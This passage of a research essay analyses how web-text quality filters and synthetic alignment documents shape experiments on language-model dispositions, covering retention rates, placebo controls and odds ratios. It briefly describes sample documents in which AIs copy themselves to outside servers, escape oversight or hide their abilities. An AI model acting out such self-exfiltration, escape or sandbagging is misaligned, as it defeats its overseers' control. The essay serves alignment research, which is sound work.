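| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 3% | 16% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 3% | 23% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4% | 13% |
| Software | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11% | 12% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 16% | 23% |
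| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 17% | 23% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% | 56% | 30% |

AI is not one of the 24 topics, so we have to guess how much of the text about it the filters kept. Discussion of robot films and games probably falls under entertainment or games, and explanations of machine learning under science and technology or software. The FineWeb-Edu filter was about 20 times as likely to keep text on science and technology as text on entertainment, while the DCLM filter was only about twice as likely. If the filters treat pages about AI like other pages on the same topic, FineWeb-Edu's text about AI has shifted heavily towards explanation, much as in the invented example, and DCLM's has shifted much less.

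Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's filter kept far more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu's did. This makes it less likely that experiments on DCLM have missed most of the forum arguments and fan fiction about AI. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours sites such as Britannica, Wikisource and phys.org, and cuts back on newspapers and fan fiction. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu are also worse at predicting text from Reddit, Gab and 4chan than models trained on its parent collection, FineWeb, which suggests that the educational filter removed a good deal of argumentative forum writing.

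A retention rate measured for one of these corpora can't be used as an estimate for the other. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the top 1,000 websites among the pages each classifier selected as high quality from one 2021 web snapshot, and only 368 sites appear on both lists.

Retention rates for broad categories are also less informative about DCLM than about FineWeb-Edu. Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on randomly chosen pages, mixed to match the topic and format proportions of one of the filtered corpora. Matching FineWeb-Edu's proportions produced 84% of that filter's average benchmark improvement, but matching DCLM's produced only 35%. Most of the benefit of DCLM's filter therefore seems to come from which pages it picks within a category. For instance, it might keep many comment threads about AI, but mainly those in which someone patiently explains something.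 Researchers can look for this by reading samples of accepted and rejected pages from the same category side by side.

### How much of DCLM is about AI

The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used as their content filter flagged 9.30% of their DCLM pretraining data and 7.88% of their midtraining data. These figures are almost certainly higher than the actual share of AI discourse, because the list favours recall (the share of relevant documents it catches) over precision (the share of flagged documents that are relevant).

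Most of the flagged documents were flagged because they contained both a term for an intelligent entity and a negative term, anywhere in the text. The lists include 128 entity terms, 172 negative verbs, 112 negative adjectives, and nouns classed as negative, such as "goals" and "consciousness", so documents match easily. For example, an article that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in one paragraph and a dangerous road in another would match. The next most common reason was a general AI term, and ordinary technical vocabulary such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominates the list of top triggers. A page about predicting crop yields with a neural network therefore counts the same as a page about a machine that rebels against its makers.

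The real share of AI discourse equals the flagged share times precision, divided by recall. If recall were 100%, the 9.30% would fall to about 4.7% at 50% precision and about 1.9% at 20% precision. Researchers could estimate precision by labelling a few hundred random flagged pages. The hand-labelled documents that Tice and colleagues used to tune the list aren't suitable for this, because the team deliberately gathered many of them from AI safety sites and from DCLM pages with science-fiction terms. The list's recall may also be lower on ordinary web text than on the documents it was tuned to catch.

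Even a corrected figure would only give AI discourse's share of the text that remains after DCLM's quality filter. Calculating a retention rate would also require running the same blocklist on the text from before the filter. False positives would cancel out only if they were equally common in both samples. They may not be, because a filter that favours explanatory text could well raise the proportion of technical pages that use AI terms without describing AI conduct.

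### Counting harmful text

Some hypotheses concern text about bad behaviour in general rather than AI in particular. Several groups have measured how much harmful text web corpora contain. Minder and colleagues classed 5.5% of the tokens in their sample of Dolma 3 as harmful, and 4.7% of the distinct documents. These figures don't apply directly to DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, because Dolma 3 is a different mixture and repeats its better documents two to seven times.

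It also includes a great many false alarms. The 4.7% is made up of documents that the classifier scored 3 (2.7%), 4 (1.0%) and 5 (1.0%) for harm. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged 61% of the 5s benign, also gave a lower score to 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s that it checked. A document downgraded from 4 might still deserve a 3, so suppose that all the 4s are harmful, along with 15% of the 3s and 39% of the 5s. This generous reading gives

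0.15 × 2.7% + 1.0% + 0.39 × 1.0% ≈ 1.8%

So by Claude's judgement, at most about 1.8% of the documents were both flagged and harmful, well under half of the 4.7%. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

That classifier comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes that every new dataset come with a "data safety report card". The card charts how many documents in a sample get each score from 0 to 5. It also gives the frequency, per million tokens, of phrases from 14 lists on subjects such as violent crime, hate and election fraud.

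Comparing a card for FineWeb with one for FineWeb-Edu would quickly show what the educational filter does to harmful text. Maini and colleagues instead compare original FineWeb text with versions that a language model had rephrased to explain the dangers. Harmful phrases were much rarer in the rephrased text. We can't infer from this whether they are also rarer in FineWeb-Edu, because its filter selects pages without rewriting them.

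Even with both cards, researchers would learn little about text that might affect dispositions. The phrase lists are crude. Both "suicide hotline" and "give up" count towards self-harm, and "defamation lawsuit" counts as defamation. None of the 14 lists is about misconduct by AI systems, though one on the abuse of code interpreters includes "escape sandbox" and "disable safeguards". The scoring instructions mainly cover profanity, insults, sex, violence, crime and risky advice. A politely written story about an AI that deceives its developers could score 0, so a corpus with a clean card might still contain many such stories.

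Mendu and colleagues make a distinction that would help here, between "toxic" pages, which promote a harm, and "topical" pages, which discuss it, as a news report or a guide to suicide prevention does. Across Common Crawl, FineWeb and the older C4 corpus, they found that 2.1% to 4.1% of the text was toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% was topical. Their classifier often confused the two when a page reported someone else's hateful words. For hate and violence, it found only 44% of the toxic pages in the test set, and 59% of the pages it labeled toxic were in fact toxic.

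A similar distinction for AI discourse would separate an essay that warns about deceptive AI from a text that approves of it. A developer who wants to remove toxic text can safely keep the topical pages, but in a disposition experiment the warnings may matter as much as anything else. Tice and colleagues suspect that a model learns how to expect AIs to behave from discussion of AI, including the technical literature on AI safety, so it makes sense to give warnings their own row in the retention table.

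### A warning from toxicity research

Developers sometimes assume that a quality filter has already removed toxic text. *Apertus* (2025), which documents an open multilingual language model, reports that the model's developers applied a toxicity filter to most of their web text. They skipped FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu (the part of DCLM that passes the FineWeb-Edu classifier) because they considered both already filtered.

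An earlier study gives reason to doubt this assumption. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two older corpora, C4 and the Pile. For some models they used a quality filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and for others a toxicity filter based on Perspective API, which scores text for insults, obscenity and threats. They then gave each model prompts likely to draw out offensive text and measured how much of its output was toxic.

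Toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it and at answering questions on other subjects. Quality filtering made them better at answering most kinds of question and at recognising toxic text, but also made them produce more of it.

Comparing the amount of toxic text on each side of the quality filter would not have predicted this increase in toxic output. Longpre and colleagues found hardly any difference in profanity or toxicity between pages classed as high and low quality, although the most toxic documents tended to score higher for quality. This is perhaps because books are well written but also contain a lot of strong language and sex. That can't be the whole explanation, because an inverse filter, which removed the highest-quality text instead, also increased toxic output. They conclude that the effects of filtering can't be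 predicted from the characteristics of the text.

The study shows that a filter meant to improve the text can make a model's behaviour worse, so researchers can't predict the direction of a filter's effect from its purpose. It doesn't show that training on FineWeb-Edu makes a model more toxic, let alone less aligned. The study used an older classifier design, and its strictest quality filter kept 46% of C4, while the filters for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep only 8% to 10% of their input. Offensive language is also different from deception or power-seeking.

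Maini and colleagues got a similarly surprising result with a filter aimed directly at safety. They trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary data, including FineWeb-Edu, and another only on documents with a safety score of 0. After safety training and some fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the model trained on ordinary data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained on filtered data complied with 43.8%. The researchers think the second model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but a five-point difference between two training runs could also be chance.

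### Tone, conduct and rare text

A single retention rate for a broad label can obscure changes within it. "Fiction about AI" covers both loyal robots and murderous ones, so a filter that kept exactly 10% of the genre could still change the balance between them. Researchers can split the label by what the AI does and whether the text approves, then calculate a rate for each part. Tone is harder to label. Two essays may make the same argument about the risk of deception, one soberly, as an engineering problem, and the other as a prophecy of doom, and a filter trained on friendly explanations may well score the sober one higher.

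Wettig and colleagues provide some evidence of how much category labels miss. They measured perplexity on held-out text (higher perplexity means worse prediction). It was 12.1 for a model trained on unfiltered text, 14.7 for one trained on text selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter, and 14.0 for one trained on text selected by the DCLM filter. Models trained on random pages with the same topic and format shares as the filtered corpora had perplexities of only 12.9 and 12.5, respectively. By this measure, the filters changed the training text much more by selecting pages within each category than by changing the category shares.

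A count also can't show whether a model learns anything from a kind of text that has become rare. The 150 million tokens of AI fiction left in the invented example would be 3% of the 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining, which had a large effect. The comments that Minder and colleagues inserted were an even smaller share of the training text and also changed the model's choices. But in both cases the added text repeated one consistent message. Stories on the web contradict one another, so the same number of tokens might have a weaker effect, or none. Finding out would require training a model with the rejected stories put back.

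## Deciding whether added documents must pass the filter

The quality filters for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep only web pages that score above a threshold. Researchers who add documents to either corpus have to decide whether to filter those too. Suppose a team has generated a million documents about AI systems that behave well. Filtering them might remove most of the stories and conversations among them. If the team doesn't filter them, the treated corpus may differ from the control corpus in style and quality as well as content.

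Tice and colleagues appear to have added their synthetic documents unfiltered. They report the prompt, the models that wrote the documents and the cost, but describe no step in which they scored the results with DCLM's classifier. Filtering might have made little difference, because most of the documents would probably have passed. Language models wrote all of them, from a prompt that asked for text that was "clear and easy to follow", and DCLM's classifier was trained largely on answers written by GPT-4. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which gives high scores to school material, would probably have rejected more of them, especially the science fiction and film synopses.

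### How a threshold changes the mixture

The table shows how many of 1,000 documents might pass a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's, at the main release's cut-off of 3 and the looser release's cut-off of 2. The pass rates are invented.

| Genre | Documents generated | Pass rate at 2 | Kept at 2 | Pass rate at 3 | Kept at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapters | 200 | 98% | 196 | 90% | 180 |
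| Research papers | 200 | 90% | 180 | 60% | 120 |
| Lecture transcripts | 100 | 90% | 90 | 60% | 60 |
| News articles | 200 | 60% | 120 | 15% | 30 |
| Stories | 200 | 20% | 40 | 2% | 4 |
| Conversations | 100 | 24% | 24 | 6% | 6 |
| All documents | 1,000 | 65% | 650 | 40% | 400 |

Stories and conversations make up 30% of the original documents, but about 10% of those that pass the looser cut-off and 2.5% of those that pass the stricter one. The share of textbook chapters grows from 20% to 45%. The team wanted to test a varied collection but would end up testing mostly textbooks and papers. If the model then behaved no better than the control, nobody could tell whether stories about good AI are ineffective or too few of them were left.

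Generating more documents would restore the quantity but not the variety. To get 1,000 documents at the stricter cut-off, the team would have to generate 2,500, and only 25 of the 1,000 would be stories or conversations. The extra documents would cost much less than training the model. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, the 5.5 billion tokens added to one of their models would cost about $2,750, or $6,900 if only 40% passed the filter, while training the model cost about $35,000.

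The team could instead keep the best-scoring 40% of each genre, which preserves the balance between genres. But the classifier would still favour some documents within a genre. A story in which the AI explains its reasons at length might well outscore one in which it simply acts.

Filtering can also spoil a comparison between documents about good and bad conduct. Suppose 60% of the documents about aligned choices pass the filter but only 45% of those about misaligned choices do, perhaps because these read more like thrillers. The two sets then differ in genre and style as well as in what the AI does. A team that filters both sets should generate the documents in pairs with the same scenario and genre, and keep a pair only if both documents pass.

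### Which questions call for filtering

The main argument for filtering is that the treated and control corpora should differ only in content, but a quality filter is a poor way to achieve this. Documents that score above the threshold may still read quite unlike the web pages around them. Many of the sample documents that Tice and colleagues print have much the same layout, with separate headings for what the AI did, why it did it, and why it rejected the alternative. A document with this layout can still score very well.

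Poor quality is also an unlikely explanation for a large effect on dispositions. If low-quality text made a model less able, its answers to two-choice questions should become more random, which would pull its misalignment rate towards 50%. The aligned documents instead lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 9%. The misaligned documents raised it to 51%, which is harder to interpret because a loss of ability could produce such a small rise.

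Filtering is clearly right when the question is what would happen if people published more stories about good AI on the web. Those stories would reach a model only through a developer's usual processing, so the experimenters should add them to the raw pool and apply every step to them, including the removal of duplicates. The share that survives is part of the answer. At the invented pass rates above, a filter that keeps text with a score of 3 or more would remove 98% of the stories, so an author who hoped to influence future models would have a better chance with a textbook.

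A developer who adds its own collection of documents doesn't face this obstacle, because developers commonly add curated and synthetic text after filtering the web. The training corpus for SmolLM2, a family of small open models, combines FineWeb-Edu with programming questions from Stack Overflow, a mathematics collection and Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DCLM, also sets up a separate competition track for participants who mix web pages with text from other sources. Researchers who want to know how a collection would affect such a developer's model should add it as the developer would, usually without the web filter.

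Checking what the documents depict would be more useful than checking their quality. One of the aligned samples that Tice and colleagues print is a lecture transcript in which an AI has already copied itself to outside servers. The AI turns down a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly to preserve its own autonomy. Another sample is a science fiction passage in which an AI that has escaped human oversight puts aside its plans for conquest and decides to reflect on its purpose. These choices are better than the alternatives, but odd models of good conduct. A quality filter could easily pass both documents, but a language model asked to judge the AI's behaviour would probably flag them.

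### Giving the control placebo documents

For most experiments on dispositions, it is best to add the documents unfiltered, report their classifier scores, and give the control run placebo documents from the same generator. The scores show readers how far the additions depart from the baseline corpus. The team should report them separately for each genre, along with the share of documents that would have passed. To calculate that share for DCLM, which has no fixed cut-off, the team needs the lowest score among the tenth of pages that were kept.

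Placebo documents control for differences that a filter would not remove. The more closely they match the treatment documents, the more of these differences they rule out as explanations.

| Text added to the control | Remaining differences from the treated run |
|---|---|
| None | Amount of training, synthetic style, subject, conduct described |
| Ordinary text | Synthetic style, subject, conduct described |
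| Synthetic documents on another subject | Subject, conduct described |
| Synthetic documents on the same dilemmas, without a decision | Conduct described |
| Synthetic documents in which the AI makes the opposite choice | Conduct described, with an effect possible in both runs |

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The control trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text from Dolmino, an existing open training mixture. All the models then learned the task from examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. On test cases where the policies conflict, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time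 and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The ordinary text in the control rules out extra training as the cause, but not an effect of synthetic prose. That hardly matters in this experiment, because a style common to both sets of documents couldn't have shifted the two models in opposite directions. It would matter much more in a study with only the charter model and the control.

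*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a pipeline that can produce a closer match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 500 behaviours for each topic, and the pipeline combines them with about a hundred types of document to produce, for example, a podcast transcript about AIs that deceptively seek power. The researchers used it to write about three unsafe topics and three safe control topics. The match is still imperfect, because the unsafe topics share one description of the fictional background, while each safe topic has its own.

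A placebo on the same dilemmas would be closer still. Tice and colleagues' prompt contains a scenario, the action the AI took, the action it rejected, and a list of themes. A placebo prompt could present both actions as options and ask for a discussion of the same length that stops before the AI decides. The generated documents may still show a preference, so the team could ask another language model to guess the AI's decision from each one. If it guesses the aligned action much more often than the misaligned one, the placebo still conveys some of the message.

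### How far the opposite message serves as a placebo

Teams that can't afford a neutral placebo often have a model trained on documents with the opposite message. To see how far this can replace one, suppose that the effects simply add up. Let *s* be the effect of everything the two sets of documents share, such as their subject and synthetic style. Let *g* be the effect of describing good conduct and *h* the effect of describing harmful conduct. Then

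aligned model − control = *s* + *g*

misaligned model − control = *s* + *h*

aligned model − misaligned model = *g* − *h*

The shared effect *s* cancels in the last line, but we can't tell from the gap between the two models how much of it is due to the good examples. For the base models of Tice and colleagues on the article scenarios, *s* + *g* is −36 points and *s* + *h* is +6. The shared effect could be zero, with good examples lowering the misalignment rate by 36 points and bad ones raising it by 6. It could equally be −10, with good examples lowering the rate by 26 points and bad ones raising it by 16. Training a model on neutral placebo documents would let us measure *s* directly.

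The missing placebo matters more after post-training. For the models trained on the documents throughout, *s* + *g* is then −29 points (from 41% to 12%) and *s* + *h* is −14 (from 41% to 27%). If stories of bad conduct don't make a model behave better (*h* ≥ 0), *s* must be −14 or lower, so the good examples account for at most 15 of the 29 points and features that both sets share account for at least 14.

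This reading may be wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, which would make *h* negative. Their models that received the documents only in midtraining also show no sign of a helpful shared effect, with rates of 20% for the aligned documents and 47% for the misaligned ones. But OpenAI found that both kinds of document raised some alignment scores, so *s* may not be zero.

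The two sets also differ in how they present the behavior they describe. The aligned samples tend to praise the AI's decision, while some of the misaligned samples are warnings, and one textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities states that "the goal is not to endorse deception". A model might learn from such a chapter that AIs deceive, or that deception is a fault for engineers to correct. The documents with the opposite message are therefore best treated as a second intervention.

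### Why stories about good AI did worse

Whether it matters that a filter would remove stories depends partly on whether stories affect a model's dispositions. Tice and colleagues tested two collections of fiction in midtraining, each making up 1% to 2% of the text. The first was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second was new stories about a virtuous being referred to by a made-up special token instead of being called an AI. The being's behaviour followed a list of principles for good AI character, and the stories covered many places, periods and conflicts.

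Both did far worse than the team's main documents, which describe AI systems in situations like those in the test. When the team added those targeted documents to the same filtered corpus in midtraining, the misalignment rate fell to 2% on the article scenarios and 1% on the textbook ones. Tice and colleagues describe the fiction results as negative.

They report one partial exception, in which the special-token stories lowered the misalignment rate below that of the unfiltered control when the prompt identified the model as the special token. But the models with the stories were trained on text from which the content filter had removed most discussion of AI. That filter alone lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31%, so a model with the stories could beat the unfiltered control even if the stories had no effect. A fairer control is a model trained on the same filtered text without the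 stories and given the same prompt.

Genre is the most obvious explanation for the poor results, but little direct evidence supports it. The targeted documents also include science fiction passages and film synopses, and Tice and colleagues don't report results for these separately. They put more weight on two other explanations.

One is density, because many of the tokens in fiction go to scenery, plot and other characters. The rewritten collection has 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens, or about 169,000 tokens per text, the length of a novel. The model reads at most 16,384 tokens at a time in midtraining, so a text of that length would be split into ten or more pieces, and the AI companion might barely appear in some of them. The special-token collection has 28,872 stories of about 12,000 tokens each. By contrast, documents in the part of the targeted set that OpenAI later used average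 about 1,500 tokens, and nearly all of them are about a single decision by an AI. At that length, the 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added in midtraining would contain over 300,000 such decisions.

The other explanation is that the targeted documents are closer to the test than the stories are. The team wrote the targeted documents from the test questions, whereas the stories mostly show good behaviour when little is at stake. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply an example of loyalty on a river raft to a question about copying its own weights. The targeted documents' success on the textbook scenarios doesn't count against this explanation, because those scenarios cover the same themes, such as deception and power-seeking.

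Baines and colleagues provide some evidence that closeness matters even when density stays the same. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the other two. Earlier training on the charter documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. When they replaced the documents that demonstrated the two rules with the same number of tokens describing clerks who follow them, the improvement shrank in both models.

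This supports the view that examples work best when they resemble the test, although the researchers trained most of their models only once. It doesn't show that textbooks work better than stories in general, because a story can demonstrate a decision in detail and a textbook can describe good behaviour without giving any examples.

Researchers could separate these explanations by writing each scenario as both a short story and a report, keeping the length and the share of text about the AI's decision the same. Doing this for high-stakes and everyday scenarios would give four sets of documents. None of them should go through an educational filter, because the filter would probably keep most of the reports and only a few unusual stories.

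*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a simpler version of this design to study compassion. It compares synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, with question-and-answer pairs with similar content, in which one AI asks a question and another answers with compassion. The documents are longer than the pairs, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of form from that of length. A quality filter would add another difference. DCLM's classifier was trained on instructions and answers, so it might score the pairs higher, whereas FineWeb-Edu's might score the reports higher.

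### What the added documents cost in ability

Adding unfiltered text might also make a model less capable. Tice and colleagues tested their post-trained models on seven capability benchmarks. The control averaged 49%, and the models with aligned documents added to ordinary text averaged 45% to 47%. The team suggests that this loss of 2 to 4 points may be partly due to using DCLM as the baseline corpus. DCLM's makers had tuned it heavily on benchmarks that include four of the seven, so adding text not tuned this way could be expected to lower those scores.

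Li and colleagues tuned extensively, running 416 baseline experiments with different training sets and amounts of compute. They judged the results mainly by MMLU, by an average over 22 tasks that give stable results in small models, and by an average over all 53 tasks.

If the suggestion is right, scores should fall mostly on the four tests used to tune DCLM: MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). They should fall less on the other three, which cover following instructions, recalling facts and manipulating the letters in words. The table gives the average for each group, calculated from the published scores.

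| Model after post-training | Four tests used in tuning DCLM | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.8% | 35.3% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 55.5% | 33.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 56.3% | 35.0% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 57.8% | 34.7% |

Consistent with this, the model trained on aligned documents throughout lost about 7 points on the first group and 1 on the second. The misaligned documents also lowered the scores, so the good conduct in the aligned documents is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

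But the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The control scored only 11% on the test of factual recall, which left little room for a drop. In the first group, most of the loss from aligned documents came from 11-point drops on ARC Easy and PIQA. When the team added the same kind of documents to filtered text, neither drop appeared, but the mathematics score fell by 11 points. Chance differences between training runs therefore probably explain much of these losses.

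To find out whether low-scoring text causes the loss, a team could add documents that pass DCLM's classifier to one model's training data and the same number of tokens from documents that fail to another's. If low-scoring text is the cause, the second model should lose more points. The team could also add the full set to FineWeb, where the loss might be smaller because FineWeb has had less tuning on such tests. Until someone tries this, the figure of 2 to 4 points applies only to additions to DCLM.

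### Rewriting text to suit the corpus

Researchers can also rewrite unwanted text in a style closer to that of the baseline corpus. Maini and colleagues did this on a large scale for SafeLM, their 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its base corpus was the SmolLM2 mixture of FineWeb-Edu, Stack Overflow, mathematics and Cosmopedia. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests, a narrower goal than shaping how an AI behaves when it has power or could escape oversight.

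The team ran its harm classifier on every page of a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote new versions of the pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the dangers. Twelve prompts produced formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten collection has over 100 billion tokens.

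The team treated the most harmful pages, those with scores of 4 or 5, differently. It took them from FineWeb, so the educational filter would probably reject many of them. A language model turned each page into a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

Finally, the team inserted copies of a special tag at random points in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the passages' length. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful text. When it writes an answer, a search procedure can look one token ahead and drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

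Together, these measures cut the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complies with) from 38.8% to 8.4%. These rates are for models that went through safety training and then fine-tuning on mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows the rate after the team added each measure.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
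| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added | about 8% |

Rewriting accounts for only about 5 points of the 30-point improvement over ordinary data, though the rate is 10 points lower with rewritten pages than with the safest pages alone. The tags made the largest difference, but they had to be present during pretraining. A model trained with them only during fine-tuning still complied with about 30% of the requests.

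None of these comparisons controls for the effect of training on text written by Llama. The models given rewritten pages were trained on a lot of it, which may have affected their answers regardless of its subject. A suitable control would be a model trained on an equal amount of harmless web text that Llama had rewritten with the same twelve prompts.

The results also give a practical reason not to filter additions automatically. The refusal conversations lowered the attack success rate by 8.5 points, more than the rewritten pages did relative to ordinary data. The conversations are based on some of the worst pages in FineWeb, so a classifier that selects classroom material might have rejected many of them.

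## Recognising floor and ceiling effects

Even with a well-matched control and carefully chosen documents, a result can be misleading if the score has little room to change. If a control model picks the misaligned action in only 3% of scenarios, no intervention can lower that rate by more than 3 percentage points, which is a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of a scale, for example when a model already follows a rule 98% of the time. Filtered corpora make both more likely, because the quality filter may have removed text that would have made the control behave badly.

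Scores in the middle of the scale can mislead too. On a question with two possible answers, a model that doesn't understand the question scores about 50%, and so does a model that understands it but favours neither answer.

### Removing text that has already gone

Suppose researchers want to know whether fiction about AI makes models behave worse. They train one model on a filtered corpus and another on the same corpus with the AI fiction removed. The two models score the same, and the researchers conclude that the fiction is harmless.

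In the earlier invented example of retention rates, the quality filter had already cut the AI fiction in a training set from 1.5 billion tokens to 150 million. If removing all 1.5 billion tokens would lower the misalignment rate by 10 points, and the effect is proportional to the amount of text removed, then removing the remaining 150 million would lower it by 1 point. Chance differences between training runs could easily hide an effect that small.

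The effect may not be proportional to the amount of text. A model might pick up most of a tendency from a small number of stories, in which case removing the ones left in the dataset would make a visible difference. Researchers who find no difference should therefore say how much text they removed. For example, an experiment that removes 150 million tokens of AI fiction and finds no difference shows only that removing that much had no measurable effect, not that AI fiction has no effect.

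DCLM as a whole doesn't seem to have this problem, since the misalignment rate fell by 14 points when Tice and colleagues applied their content filter to it. But their result doesn't show which genres were responsible.

### Adding good examples to a well-behaved control

The crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues shows a clear ceiling effect. After fine-tuning on examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, their largest model followed the charter of fairness rules in 90% of test cases if it had trained on the charter documents and in 37% if it hadn't. The team also fine-tuned both versions on examples that openly favoured the charter over the cheapest crew. Both then followed it 98% of the time.

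The same documents had a measured effect of 53 points in the first comparison and zero in the second. Their influence in the second comparison appeared only when the team tested the two rules that the fine-tuning examples had left out.

The same thing could happen to the aligned documents of Tice and colleagues if another team added them to a better model. Tice and colleagues gave their article scenarios to three models from other developers, using the system prompt "You are an AI assistant". Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action 30% of the time, OLMo 2 7B 13% and OLMo 3 7B 14%. After post-training, their own control chose it 41% of the time, and the model with the aligned documents 12%. So OLMo 3, which went through a fuller version of the same post-training, already scored about as well as the model with the aligned documents. A team that started from OLMo 3 could have measured an improvement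 of at most 14 points, about half the 29 points Tice and colleagues found.

### Percentage points and odds

Tice and colleagues added their aligned documents to both unfiltered and filtered text, so we can compare the documents' effects on the two baselines. On the article scenarios, the documents lowered the base model's misalignment rate by 35.5 points on unfiltered text (from 44.7% to 9.2%) and by 26.7 points on filtered text (from 30.9% to 4.2%). They therefore seem to have had a larger effect on unfiltered text.

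However, that comparison is lopsided because the filtered control started at 30.9%. Its rate couldn't have fallen by 35.5 points even if the documents had eliminated every misaligned answer.

Statisticians often compare odds instead. The odds of a misaligned answer are the probability of one divided by the probability of an aligned one. If *p*₀ is the control's misalignment rate and *p*₁ the treated model's, the odds ratio is

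[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a smaller ratio means a larger improvement. The odds fell from 0.808 to 0.101 on unfiltered text, a ratio of about 0.13, and from 0.447 to 0.044 on filtered text, a ratio of about 0.10. By this measure, the documents had a slightly larger effect on filtered text.

The table shows the same calculation for all published base-model results. The team added the documents throughout training, only in midtraining, or in a billion tokens of continued pretraining at the end.

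| Scenarios and stage | Rate on unfiltered text | Rate on filtered text | Fall in points, unfiltered | Fall in points, filtered | Odds ratio, unfiltered | Odds ratio, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, throughout | 44.7% to 9.2% | 30.9% to 4.2% | 35.5 | 26.7 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Article, midtraining | 44.7% to 6.0% | 30.9% to 2.3% | 38.7 | 28.6 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Article, continued | 44.7% to 0.9% | 30.9% to 2.8% | 43.8 | 28.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
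| Textbook, throughout | 39.6% to 5.9% | 21.7% to 4.0% | 33.7 | 17.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Textbook, midtraining | 39.6% to 4.3% | 21.7% to 0.8% | 35.3 | 20.9 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Textbook, continued | 39.6% to 0.6% | 21.7% to 1.5% | 39.0 | 20.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Measured in points, the documents had a larger effect on unfiltered text in every row, but the fall on unfiltered text always exceeds the filtered control's entire rate, so the filtered rate could not have fallen as far. The odds ratios show a larger effect on filtered text in three rows, those for midtraining and for the article scenarios with documents throughout training, and a larger effect on unfiltered text in the other three. For the textbook scenarios with documents throughout training, both measures show a larger effect on unfiltered text.

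With continued pretraining, even the final ranking changes. The model with both filtering and aligned documents has the lowest rate elsewhere in the table, but here the model trained on unfiltered text has a lower rate, at 0.9% against 2.8% on the article scenarios and 0.6% against 1.5% on the textbook ones.

The better measure depends on the question. The change in percentage points is useful to a developer who wants to know how many fewer scenarios would go wrong. The odds ratio is better for comparing how strongly the documents affect two baselines, because it accounts for their different starting rates. If the documents had multiplied the odds by the same factor for the filtered model as for the unfiltered one, the filtered model's rate on the article scenarios would have been 5.3%. The observed rate was 4.2%. If the rate had instead fallen by the same number of points, it would have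 been −4.6%, which is impossible.

An odds ratio can also show whether a floor is enough to explain a small difference. Baines and colleagues changed 2% of the ambiguous fine-tuning examples so that they favoured the cheapest crew. The model with the charter documents then followed the charter 13% of the time, and its control 5%. The gap shrank from 53 points to 8, perhaps only because both scores were so low. But the odds ratio also fell, from about 15 to about 3 (a larger ratio means a larger effect here, because the outcome is a good one). The changed examples therefore weakened the documents' influence as well as pushing both scores towards the floor.

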